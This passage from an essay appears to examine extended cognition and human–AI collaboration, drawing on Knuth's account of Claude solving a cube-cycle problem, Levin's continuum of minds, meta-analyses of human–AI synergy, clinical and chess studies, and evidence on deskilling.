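*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes work of this kind. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had spent several weeks on a problem that came up while he was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. The problem concerns a cube of points, with m points along each edge. From any point one can step in three directions, and a step off the far side leads back to the near side. The task is to divide all the steps among three round trips, each of which visits every point exactly once. When m is 3, there are 27 points and 81 steps. Knuth had solved that case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, but neither had a general method.

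Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, which could write and run its own programs. He told it to record its progress in a file after every run. After 31 attempts over about an hour, it produced a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the program on every odd number up to 101. Knuth then proved that the method works for all odd numbers, and Kim Morrison translated his proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

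The search for the method ran on computers, and Knuth wrote the proof. A defender of extended cognition might still count the search as part of Stappers's thinking, since he restarted Claude when it stopped on errors and repeatedly reminded it to keep its notes. But Claude chose each next attempt and ran it, which makes it look more like a colleague than like Otto's notebook. So where the thinking happened depends on which theory of extended cognition one accepts.

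The main ideas are easier to attribute. Knuth asked the question and Claude found the construction. But one pattern Claude tried along the way was a classical sequence that Knuth had described in an earlier volume of his work. Claude may have reproduced it from its training text or worked it out independently.

People set the final goal, and Claude set many of the smaller ones. After 25 attempts, Claude noted that random search could find individual solutions but not a general construction, and it turned to pure mathematics. It did less well when Stappers later asked it to solve the problem for even numbers. In a session of about four hours, it spent the last part mostly speeding up its search, although he wanted a construction.

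Knuth praises Claude's plan of attack, and also Stappers for having the gumption to ask, so Stappers gets some credit for a search he did not carry out.

In the case of even numbers, by contrast, the proof clearly came from a machine, though a person had asked for it. Ho Boon Suan, another of Knuth's friends, had a program for this case that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had written, and he asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that it always works. The model produced a 14-page paper, which Knuth calls apparently flawless. Ho said that the machine had produced the entire paper and that he had not edited it.

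The internal differences between people and AI systems are easiest to see when something goes wrong. While Claude was stuck on the even numbers, it eventually could not write and run its search programs correctly. Knuth admits that he has been making more errors lately, but a mathematician who gets stuck does not usually forget how to set out a calculation.

Knuth also writes of his joy at learning that the problem had a neat solution. The proof is not evidence of whether Claude experienced anything, because a proof is valid whatever its author felt. The philosopher Shannon Vallor denies that AI systems experience anything. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she objects to calling them superhuman for solving problems quickly, because this leaves out consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. Her objection would stand however closely mathematicians worked with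 Claude.

### The argument from hybrids

People and AI systems now often work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. For example, Maximilian Reitbauer told Knuth that he had found a proof for another solution by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and a Claude model. Dividing the credit for that proof fairly between Reitbauer and the two models would be difficult, and perhaps pointless. A common argument concludes from such cases that there is no real distinction between human and machine intelligence.

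But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a distinction can be real even if some cases are unclear. No exact line separates the Thames from the sea, yet Oxford is on the river and a ship halfway to New York is at sea. Similarly, Knuth's proof for odd numbers was a person's work and the 14-page proof for even numbers was a machine's, however we classify Reitbauer's.

A single system can also have parts of different kinds. Concrete withstands squeezing but cracks when stretched, so builders put steel bars inside it to resist the stretching. The resulting beam can carry loads that plain concrete could not, because steel and concrete behave differently. Some accounts of extended cognition hold that tools complement the brain in much the same way. The assistant would be far less useful to the officer if it had the same strengths and weaknesses as she does.

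A defender of the argument might answer that some joint work is more like bronze, which has no separate copper and tin parts. A paragraph that the officer and her assistant have each revised six times may be like this. But copper and tin are still different metals. Likewise, the repeated revision makes it impossible to say who wrote which words, but it doesn't change how a brain or a language model works.

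Even philosophers who believe in very close integration can accept that human and machine intelligence differ. In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) argues that language models help constitute human agency rather than merely influence it from outside. Yet Noller also distinguishes the models' participation in human life, which is through language and symbols, from that of embodied human partners.

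The case for blurring the boundary is better where people and machines play the same role. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, imagines a walker in the woods who hears an unfamiliar bird and asks a talking digital companion what it is. The companion names the species using a program that classifies birdsong. A human ornithologist could have done the same. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has argued that other people can be part of the process by which someone forms a belief, but that instruments cannot. Smart finds the basis for this distinction unclear once a device can answer as a human companion would.

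Smart is right that the walker may have no reason to treat the two answers differently. But a cash machine and a bank clerk can both hand over the same £50, and nobody infers that they work in the same way. When machines take over human roles, people lose the ability to tell from the role alone whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

### Levin's continuum of minds

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, presents a stronger challenge. He denies that a sharp line ever separated two kinds of mind, so his argument does not depend on hybrids. On his view, minds lie on a continuum, whether their bodies are living, engineered or a mixture of the two.

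In Zhao's summary of Levin's framework, the Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, living things are organised in nested levels, from molecular networks through cells, tissues and organs to whole organisms, and each level pursues goals. A single cell works to keep its internal state near a set point, and large groups of cells work to maintain the shape of a body. More advanced cognition arises when the parts integrate their information, whatever they are made of. Zhao concludes that adding digital parts would be a natural extension of this hierarchy.

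Human development supports the continuum. Everyone begins as one cell and becomes a thinking adult by small steps, none of which suddenly turns mere chemistry into a mind. If there is no sharp line there, it is hard to insist on one between grown bodies and engineered ones, especially when surgeons can already put electronic devices into living bodies. Levin also arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. Someone has to alter a clock's parts to change what it does, but can reset a thermostat, train a dog, or give a person reasons. By this measure Claude is far from the clock, because its work on the even numbers improved after Stappers suggested a better tool.

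This is a good argument against the view that only living tissue could have a mind. But it does not show that people and present AI systems are close together on the continuum. Two things can be on the same continuum and still differ in ways that matter, as bath water and boiling water do. There may also be several scales instead of one. Claude solved a problem that had occupied Knuth for weeks, yet it needed constant reminders to keep its notes, so it would rank high on one scale and low on another.

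Levin does not equate present AI systems with living things either. In *Bio-inspired AI*, Dehghani and Levin (2024) write that single approaches to AI often fail to capture the essence of intelligence, and they look to biological complexity for help.

Organisms and present AI systems differ in where their goals come from. Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* contrasts organisms, which use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, with AI systems, whose aims come from outside. Claude, for example, worked on the cube because Stappers asked it to. However, Hossaini does not think this difference must last, and warns that digital systems could develop agency like that of living things even without being highly intelligent. The gap would then narrow because the machines had changed, and would do so equally for people who had never used one.

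### Machine thinking that extends into people and files

Extended cognition usually has a person at its centre. In a 2008 passage that Smart quotes, Clark says that human thinking sometimes extends into the environment, but that the organism, and especially its brain, remains the core of the process and "currently the most active element". He calls cognition "organism centered even when it is not organism bound".

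The qualification "currently" was wise, because Claude was much more active than Stappers during the hour in which it made its 31 attempts. Stappers was still at the centre in another sense, since he and Knuth had chosen the purpose of the work and he decided when to start and stop it.

Smart thinks that a machine could also be at the centre of an extended cognitive system. He calls this human-extended machine cognition, and argues that the devices through which people use online systems also let those systems use people. A service called VizWiz shows how this could work. Blind people send it photographs from their phones, and other people describe the pictures almost at once. If a program that could not make out a blurred street sign took the blind user's place, the people who described the sign would become part of the program's process.

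Smart expects two objections. Some philosophers will deny that machines have any cognition to extend, but Smart answers that few who think the mind is physical would rule out machine cognition in principle. Others will doubt that people are available and dependable enough to be parts of a machine's thinking. Smart replies that the Internet has made human help available almost all the time, so a machine can draw on that help much as a person draws on a notebook.

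The second answer is less convincing, because the people who describe photographs, like the officer's colleague, have purposes of their own. But those purposes also make it doubtful that the describers are parts of a blind person's mind when they help her, so the answer gives no reason to treat machines differently.

AI systems extend into files more easily than into people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness, ordinary computer code that prepares the model's input, runs its tools and keeps track of the task. The harness matters because a model retains nothing from one step to the next except what its next input contains. In this respect Claude was more like Otto than like Inga, because it relied on the progress file as Otto relied on his notebook.

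In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) calculates how much the organisation of such files matters. An agent searching N pages in no known order reads (N + 1)/2 of them on average to find the one it needs. With a tree-shaped index, in which each index page points to b further pages, it needs to read at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 pages, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a million pages and b = 100, the average without an index is about 500,000 pages, and the maximum with one is 4.

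Mainen also tested this on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which had to find four-letter codes stored ten to a page. With 500 codes, it read a median of 21 pages without an index and 1 page with one. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, the model's accuracy dropped from 94 to 58 per cent. Clark and Chalmers took it as a sign of coupling when a system performs worse after losing an external part, and by that standard the model was coupled to its index.

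But when the pages contained encyclopedia entries on subjects covered in its training, the model tended to make up an answer from that training instead of reading them, often producing a lot of wasted text. Otto consults his notebook routinely, so the model met his condition of regular use only when it had no relevant training to draw on.

If Otto thinks partly in his notebook, we should be willing to say that an AI agent thinks partly in its files. This is a similarity between people and machines, but it does not join any particular person to any particular machine. Both Stappers and Claude could read the progress file, and it may have helped both of them remember what Claude had tried. They could share the file and still be separate.

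### Files that imitate a colleague

An agent's files can also be based on a particular person. Zhao describes "skills", files of instructions that an AI agent loads when it needs them. In early 2026, thousands of developers began publishing skills that imitate how a colleague writes, how a supervisor advises students or how a parent talks. One is meant to preserve a person after death, although copying someone's manner falls far short of keeping them alive.

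Skills can pass on expertise. Zhao cites SkillsBench, a set of 84 tasks selected by experts, on which skills raised Claude Opus 4.5's completion rate from 22.0 to 45.3 per cent. These skills contained professional knowledge, so the result does not show that a file can capture a personality. According to Zhao, most skills that imitate people are still fixed descriptions that do not adapt to anyone.

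Companies have begun to turn their employees' messages, decisions and finished work into skills that let an AI agent answer colleagues and approve routine requests on an employee's behalf. Zhao claims that this process meets all three criteria for being part of someone's mind, including that the person and the system adapt to each other. But Zhao also says that present versions capture only a snapshot of the employee, and places them on the two lowest levels of integration. The second claim must be right, because a snapshot does not adapt to anyone.

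The charity could make a skill from the grants officer's letters and go on using it after she resigned. Like her old letters, the skill file would preserve her style, but a language model could also use it to write new refusals. Some applicants might think that she had written them, although the model would write them and the charity would decide what they were for. The file could not be part of her mind on any of the accounts of extended cognition, because she would no longer have any contact with it.

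### What the user gains

The skill reflected the officer's style because she had written letters. Some writers similarly argue that AI as a whole extends human understanding without having any of its own. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* makes this case with ideas from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. In its account, people experience a world of stable things. A cup remains the same cup as someone walks round it, and words such as "round" and "larger than" express relations that people first met in such experiences. A language model learns how the words relate to one another, so it can continue a line of reasoning fluently, but it lacks the contact with the world that lets people correct their mistakes.

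Wiltsche and Archer, in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, defend a similar position. They accept that AI systems show genuine intelligence, but deny that these systems think the way people do. Someone looking at a car first sees its changing appearances as appearances of one thing. When she notices a scratch, she stops and judges that the car is red, smooth and damaged. Language expresses that judgement, but the judgement's structure was already there in what she saw.

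This explains well why a model can write sensibly about cups without ever having seen one. The Microsoft article goes further and claims that models lack the understanding that lets people form genuinely new conceptual relations. Knuth's experience counts against this, at least in mathematics. Claude tested its ideas by running programs, gave up those that failed, and found a construction that neither Knuth nor Stappers had found. Even if Claude only combined concepts that people had invented, the origin of a concept does not settle what its user can do with it. Knuth also learned most of his mathematics from other people, and we do not conclude that he merely extends their understanding.

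Whether AI makes its users more intelligent is a further question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (2023), the philosopher Sven Nyholm approaches it through the 2016 Go match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. AlphaGo could not place its own stones on the board, so a DeepMind employee did. Nyholm imagines that this man barely knows the game and hears each move through a hidden earpiece. Anyone watching would think that he played better than the champion.

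Nyholm compares a person who relies on an AI system with the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions without understanding a word. If a program like ChatGPT replaced the book, the man would still understand no Chinese. Nyholm considers two views of such cases. The AI system may extend the user's mind and so give them a new ability, or it may only let them behave as if they had one. Nyholm reports that Chalmers himself has doubts about the first view, because ChatGPT may work too independently to extend its user's mind.

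Nyholm suggests praise as a way to tell human and machine intelligence apart. People usually earn praise through unusual effort, talent, sacrifice or some other excellence, and the man with the earpiece has shown none of these. But praise depends on more than intelligence. We may praise a slow student who works hard more than a brilliant one who does not, without thinking she is more intelligent. Nyholm also accepts that the user could deserve praise if the system were part of his mind and if praise could depend on what happens there, so the test partly assumes an answer to the question it is meant to settle.

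It is more useful to ask what the person can now do with the result. Knuth did not find Claude's construction, but he proved that it works. He then showed that exactly 760 constructions of the same general type work for all odd numbers, and looked through several of them for a nicer one. He clearly understood something new. The man with the earpiece could not explain his moves or notice if AlphaGo made a bad one. The officer may be like Knuth when she works through a ranking with her assistant, and like the man with the earpiece when she reads one out at a meeting.

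The line between natural and artificial intelligence is harder to draw for groups. Nyholm cites the philosopher Christian List, who holds that any organised group that acts as an agent resembles an artificial intelligence, because its intelligence does not belong naturally to any one member. If List is right, a charity's intelligence is already artificial in this sense before the charity uses AI, although each member still has her own mind.

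### Whether being part of a mind gives an AI system moral status

If an assistant can be part of someone's mind, it might seem to deserve some of the protection we give people. Clark and Chalmers's comparison between damaging Otto's notebook and injuring Otto lends some support to this idea.

A company that deleted the officer's notes could therefore seriously wrong her, and might owe her more than the price of the software, but it would not wrong the notes. Someone who smashes a person's artificial leg also wrongs that person, though the leg has no interests. Being part of a mind is not enough to give something interests, because otherwise Otto's notebook would have acquired them when he came to rely on it.

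Whether an AI system has interests depends on what the system itself is like, especially whether anything can be good or bad for it. Vallor says present systems cannot feel pain or joy. Someone who agrees with Levin would probably ask how far along the continuum a particular system is, and a functionalist would ask what its internal states do. None of them could tell whether a system has interests from how closely it works with its user. Noller, who thinks language models help constitute human agency, still concludes that we should govern them as elements of that agency and not as autonomous moral subjects.

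An AI system could also have interests without being part of anyone's mind. If the officer's assistant ever had interests and was also part of her mind, she could no longer treat changes to it as a private matter, like changing her own habits, because they might harm someone else. The same reasoning applies to people who become part of a machine's thinking. When an agent consults the officer, she may briefly be part of its process, but she still has her own rights, such as the right to a lunch break.

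## Do people and AI systems perform better together than apart?

If an AI system works differently from a person, each could catch mistakes that the other misses. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI system alone, and to the two together.

Augmentation means that a person and an AI system do better together than the person does alone. Synergy means that they do better together than either does alone. Suppose 100 of the charity's applications break the fund's rules. The grants officer finds 70 of them alone, the assistant finds 85 alone, and the two together find 80. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the charity would have caught more by leaving the job to the assistant.

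Arguments for extended cognition mostly concern augmentation. Clark and Chalmers ask what happens when a person loses a tool, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an AI extender by the benefit that disappears with it. Neither test covers how well the tool would perform without the person. The answer was obvious for Otto's notebook, which can do nothing by itself. But the officer's assistant can rank applications without her. If her changes make the ranking worse, a philosopher could still count the assistant as part of her mind, but the charity would have a reason to take her out of the process.

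Anyone who hopes that people will keep a lasting role in joint intelligence because of what they contribute therefore needs evidence of synergy. People may also stay involved because law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, note that augmentation is a sensible measure in such cases. But the person would then stay even if the results were worse.

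### What the meta-analyses found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each of the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically lie about 10 points from the average, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

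On average, human-AI pairs did better than people working alone by 0.64 (augmentation), but worse than the better partner working alone by 0.23 (no synergy).

Results differed widely between tasks. Pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or a picture. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that partners can share creative work because it combines insight with routine filling-in. But in most of the decision experiments, both partners made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

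Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Pairs had a synergy of 0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI system, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI system was better. One team used the same design for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the system. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system, which was still below the system's own 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine.

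Most of these experiments used older systems that sort things into categories, so the results might not apply to language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The dataset now has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35.

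The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI system alone. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to 0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The two analyses cover different experiments, so they don't show that synergy has become rarer since 2024. But more capable models have evidently not been enough to produce synergy.

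### When a person's corrections help

The same person can improve one AI system's results and worsen another's. Suppose the assistant judges 1,000 applications and gets 90 per cent of them right. The officer reviews its answers, corrects 30 per cent of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the 900 right answers. She fixes 30 answers but makes 45 others wrong, so the pair gets 885 right, or 88.5 per cent, which is worse than the assistant alone.

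Now suppose the assistant is right only 70 per cent of the time. She corrects 90 of its 300 errors and changes 35 of its 700 right answers to wrong ones, so the pair is right 75.5 per cent of the time. She judges its answers as well as before, but there are more errors for her to correct and fewer right answers for her to change.

In general, let a be the share of the assistant's answers that are right, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. The accuracy of the pair is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c. This equals the assistant's own accuracy when she corrects as many answers as she wrongly overrides, so that (1 − a)c = aw, or a = c/(c + w). With c = 0.30 and w = 0.05, that is 0.30/0.35, or about 86 per cent. If the assistant were right 99 per cent of the time and she still corrected 30 per cent of its errors, she would improve accuracy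 only if she wrongly overrode fewer than one in 330 of its right answers.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version. When the AI system is the more accurate partner and the pair keeps any answer on which both agree, there is synergy if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. They also reanalysed seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer and then made a final decision. They found synergy in three. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the doctors, whose overrides were wrong more often than right.

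In one of these studies, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. By our calculation from the published counts, they corrected 66 per cent of its errors and rejected 20 per cent of its right answers. Their final accuracy was 77 per cent. In another, 21 doctors judged video clips of growths in the bowel with a real system that was right 73 per cent of the time. They corrected 42 per cent of its errors and rejected 5.5 per cent of its right answers. Their final accuracy was 80 per cent, up from 77 per cent before they saw its advice. The radiologists corrected a larger share of errors but were still less accurate than their system alone, because they also rejected so many of its right answers.

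The calculation leaves out several things:

- It treats the officer's habits as fixed. As the assistant improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot, and she may stop looking for them. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages the corrections that synergy requires.
- It ignores how well she would do alone. If she would get 80 per cent right without the assistant, 75.5 per cent is no achievement.
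- It counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some rare errors, for instance in reading X-rays or deciding on bail, are so costly that preventing them may be worth a loss of average accuracy.
- It assumes that the assistant answers every case and she reviews every answer, which is only one way to share the work.

### Medical trials with language models

Medicine has some of the best evidence on language models because several trials randomly assigned doctors to work with or without one and also tested the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use ordinary reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to their scores, but Margondai and colleagues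 report that GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT customised to collaborate with doctors. It combined the doctor's assessment with its own and critiqued both. Some doctors saw its opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors with ordinary resources, and the order made no significant difference.

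*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult cases of kidney disease with 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Model alone | Doctors with the model |
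|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, model's opinion first | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor's opinion first | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 77% | 58% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. In every row, the doctors who used the model did worse than the model alone.

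In the kidney trial, clinicians failed to take good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They corrected their answer in only 85 of the 178 instances where their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in just 1 of the 69 instances where GPT-5's suggestion was wrong and their first answer was right.

Another trial gives more reason to worry about bad advice from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched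 it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent if not. The trial was small, so that difference might be due to chance. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to wait for independent results on its benefits.

These results do not show that hospitals could do without doctors. People had prepared the written cases by collecting the relevant facts and leaving out most of the irrelevant ones, so even "the model alone" depended on human work. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their results cannot settle whether AI should replace doctors, because real clinical information is much messier. Still, in the part of the work that these trials measured, doctors working with the model were less accurate than the model alone.

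### Programming and forecasting

Workplace trials usually compare people with and without AI, so they can show augmentation but not synergy. AI agents can now complete many programming tasks without help, so future trials could also test agents working alone. In field trials with 4,867 software developers, which Margondai and colleagues review, those with an AI tool completed 26 per cent more tasks. In a smaller trial, 16 experienced developers working on programs they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about present systems. But the developers' mistake is a reason not to rely on people's own impressions of how well they work with AI.

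Forecasting suits this kind of research because predictions can eventually be checked against events. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment with 78 people in 26 teams. Twelve teams worked without a language model, and 14 could use one of four models. The researcher measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Multiplied by 100, the score is 4 for an 80 per cent forecast of an event that happens, and 25 for a 50 per cent forecast, whatever the outcome.

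Some forecasters with access to a model adopted its answer, some used it to check their own guess, and some reasoned back and forth with it. The forecasters' own abilities predicted their accuracy, but the models' benchmark scores did not. Participants chose how to use the model, and the more able ones may have preferred a different style from the others, so these results don't justify recommending back-and-forth reasoning to everyone.

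More accurate forecasts also don't always serve an organisation's goals. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a field experiment in shops in which automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecast covered a short period. It also describes a bakery business where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. Because the bakery had chosen to measure forecast accuracy, somebody still had to notice that sales had fallen.

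### What chess engines left for people to add

Chess is the best-known case of people and machines doing better together. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments open to people, chess programs, and teams that combined the two, which players called centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur team consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human. The human members made the final decision on each move, and reported that it helped to know their program's strengths and weaknesses.

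Shoresh and Loewenstein studied how long such an advantage can last by simulating centaurs. Maia, a program trained only on human games to play like a strong amateur, took the human's place. Its partner was Leela, a program that had learned by playing against itself. When the two picked different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a fixed opponent, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

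When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone won 40 per cent of the points and Leela alone won 35 per cent. With a powerful chess engine as manager, the team won up to 50 per cent. With a manager that had learned only from the results of games the two played together, it won 54 per cent. So learning about the partners helped a manager more than being excellent at chess, as the centaur players had said.

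The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. Both managers still achieved a small synergy at the first step, but neither did at the next two. Maia could still contribute, but its useful moves had become rare and hard to recognise. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game found substantial gains even in the most unequal team, mostly by following Leela and only occasionally choosing Maia's move.

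A person working with a modern engine is probably in a similar position. The person may sometimes be right when the engine is wrong, but someone who overrules it without knowing when that is will usually do worse. However, the simulation leaves out some of what people did in the freestyle tournaments, such as configuring their programs, which some researchers consider the real source of the centaurs' success. Chess is also unusual in that everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas people can disagree about whether the charity should fund a youth theatre or a food bank, and a better engine would not settle that.

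### What makes a pair succeed

Partners can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compares doctors with several language models, which failed to list the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed it, individual doctors named it 30 to 38 per cent of the time. A doctor who is less accurate than a model overall can still identify diagnoses that the model misses.

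This is in tension with some accounts of extended minds. Zhao's criteria for treating an AI system as part of a person's thinking include that it should decide and organise information as that person does. If the officer's assistant copied her judgement perfectly, it would overlook the same faults in an application as she does, so it would save her time but could not correct her. The systems that match a person most closely are therefore likely to produce little synergy.

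When people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining their answers can improve accuracy only if there is a way to tell whose answer to trust. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tests a simple way to do this. In judging whether statements were factually correct, an AI system was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for people. The researchers then gave people only the cases in which the system's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these cases, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the system 60.5 per cent. Using people's answers for these cases and the system's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

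This was synergy with a partner that was much stronger overall, although the gain was only 1.6 percentage points. It depended on a measure of confidence that matched the system's actual accuracy fairly well, which language models often fail to provide when users simply ask how sure they are. The people's role was also unusual because the software called on them when it needed help, much as the inbox agent might stop to ask the grants officer about a charity's accounts. We calculate that this happened in about 15 per cent of cases. The people did not review the system or decide when to step in.

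Dividing a task is another way to keep two partners from making the same decision. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They caution that the experiments differed in other ways too, so the division may not have caused the better results. Dividing the task does help explain the work on Knuth's problem, where Claude searched for a construction and Knuth proved it correct, so neither spent time second-guessing the other.

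The grants officer could divide her work in a similar way. The assistant could check the arithmetic in every budget while she visits the youth theatre to see whether anyone comes to rehearsals. She would then bring information the assistant lacks, instead of a second opinion on the same documents. The charity would need to revise this division as the assistant improved. If the assistant took over all the easy applications, the officer might lose the practice she needs for the difficult ones.

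## What happens to people's own judgement when AI shares their thinking?

Suppose the grants officer, after two years with her assistant, reads a budget without it and misses an error she would once have spotted. Her skill may have moved into the person-AI system, in which case she and the assistant together still catch such errors as reliably as she once did alone. Or she may have lost the skill, and now miss such errors even with the assistant's help. Her opinions may also have changed. If the assistant has kept adding praise for youth theatres to her letters, she may now favour them without knowing why, and testing her on budgets would not reveal this.

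Discussions of what AI does to people's minds often fail to distinguish between moving a skill to a tool, losing the skill, and acquiring an opinion without noticing. A defender of extended cognition has no reason to regret the first, since Otto also relies on his notebook for what he can't remember. The other two are harder to defend.

### Doctors working with the software off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI software for spotting growths. The software was then active only on some dates, so the same 19 doctors worked both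 with and without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, though its true size could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

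With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. A hospital that compared only days with and without the software would conclude that AI improved detection by about 3 percentage points, but the doctors' rate before the software arrived was higher than both, at 28.4 per cent. If their skill had simply moved into the combination of doctor and software, the two together should have matched that earlier rate. They fell short of it, but the difference could be due to chance.

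The fall in unaided detection may also have other causes, because the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres more room for other patients. They did almost twice as many of these examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those earlier rates were partly due to luck.

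Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such software become less motivated and focused without it. A doctor who relaxes on the days without AI might regain focus within a week if the software were removed permanently. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy for deskilling.

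### How to tell the outcomes apart

If people do worse on their own after using AI, they may have lost a skill, or the skill may have moved to the combination of person and AI. To tell which, researchers need at least three scores: the person alone before using AI, the person alone afterwards, and the person with AI afterwards. They also need to see what happens when the AI makes a mistake, since the pair can score well even if the person contributes nothing.

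| Outcome | Person alone, compared with before AI | Person with AI, compared with the person alone before AI | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill has moved | Worse | At least as good | The pair still copes when the AI system is wrong |
| The person has lost the skill | Worse | Worse, at least when the AI system is wrong | The ability does not return after a short time without AI |
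| A belief has changed unnoticed | Possibly no different | Possibly no different | Opinions differ between people randomly given assistants with different slants, and those people do not notice the slant |

Asking people how they get on with AI is a poor way to learn what it does to their judgement. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students. Almost all of them reported in surveys that AI helped their teams reach their goals or save time, but in focus groups students described giving up their own judgement to it.

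### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted mistakes in an AI assistant's answers to see whether people would catch them. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

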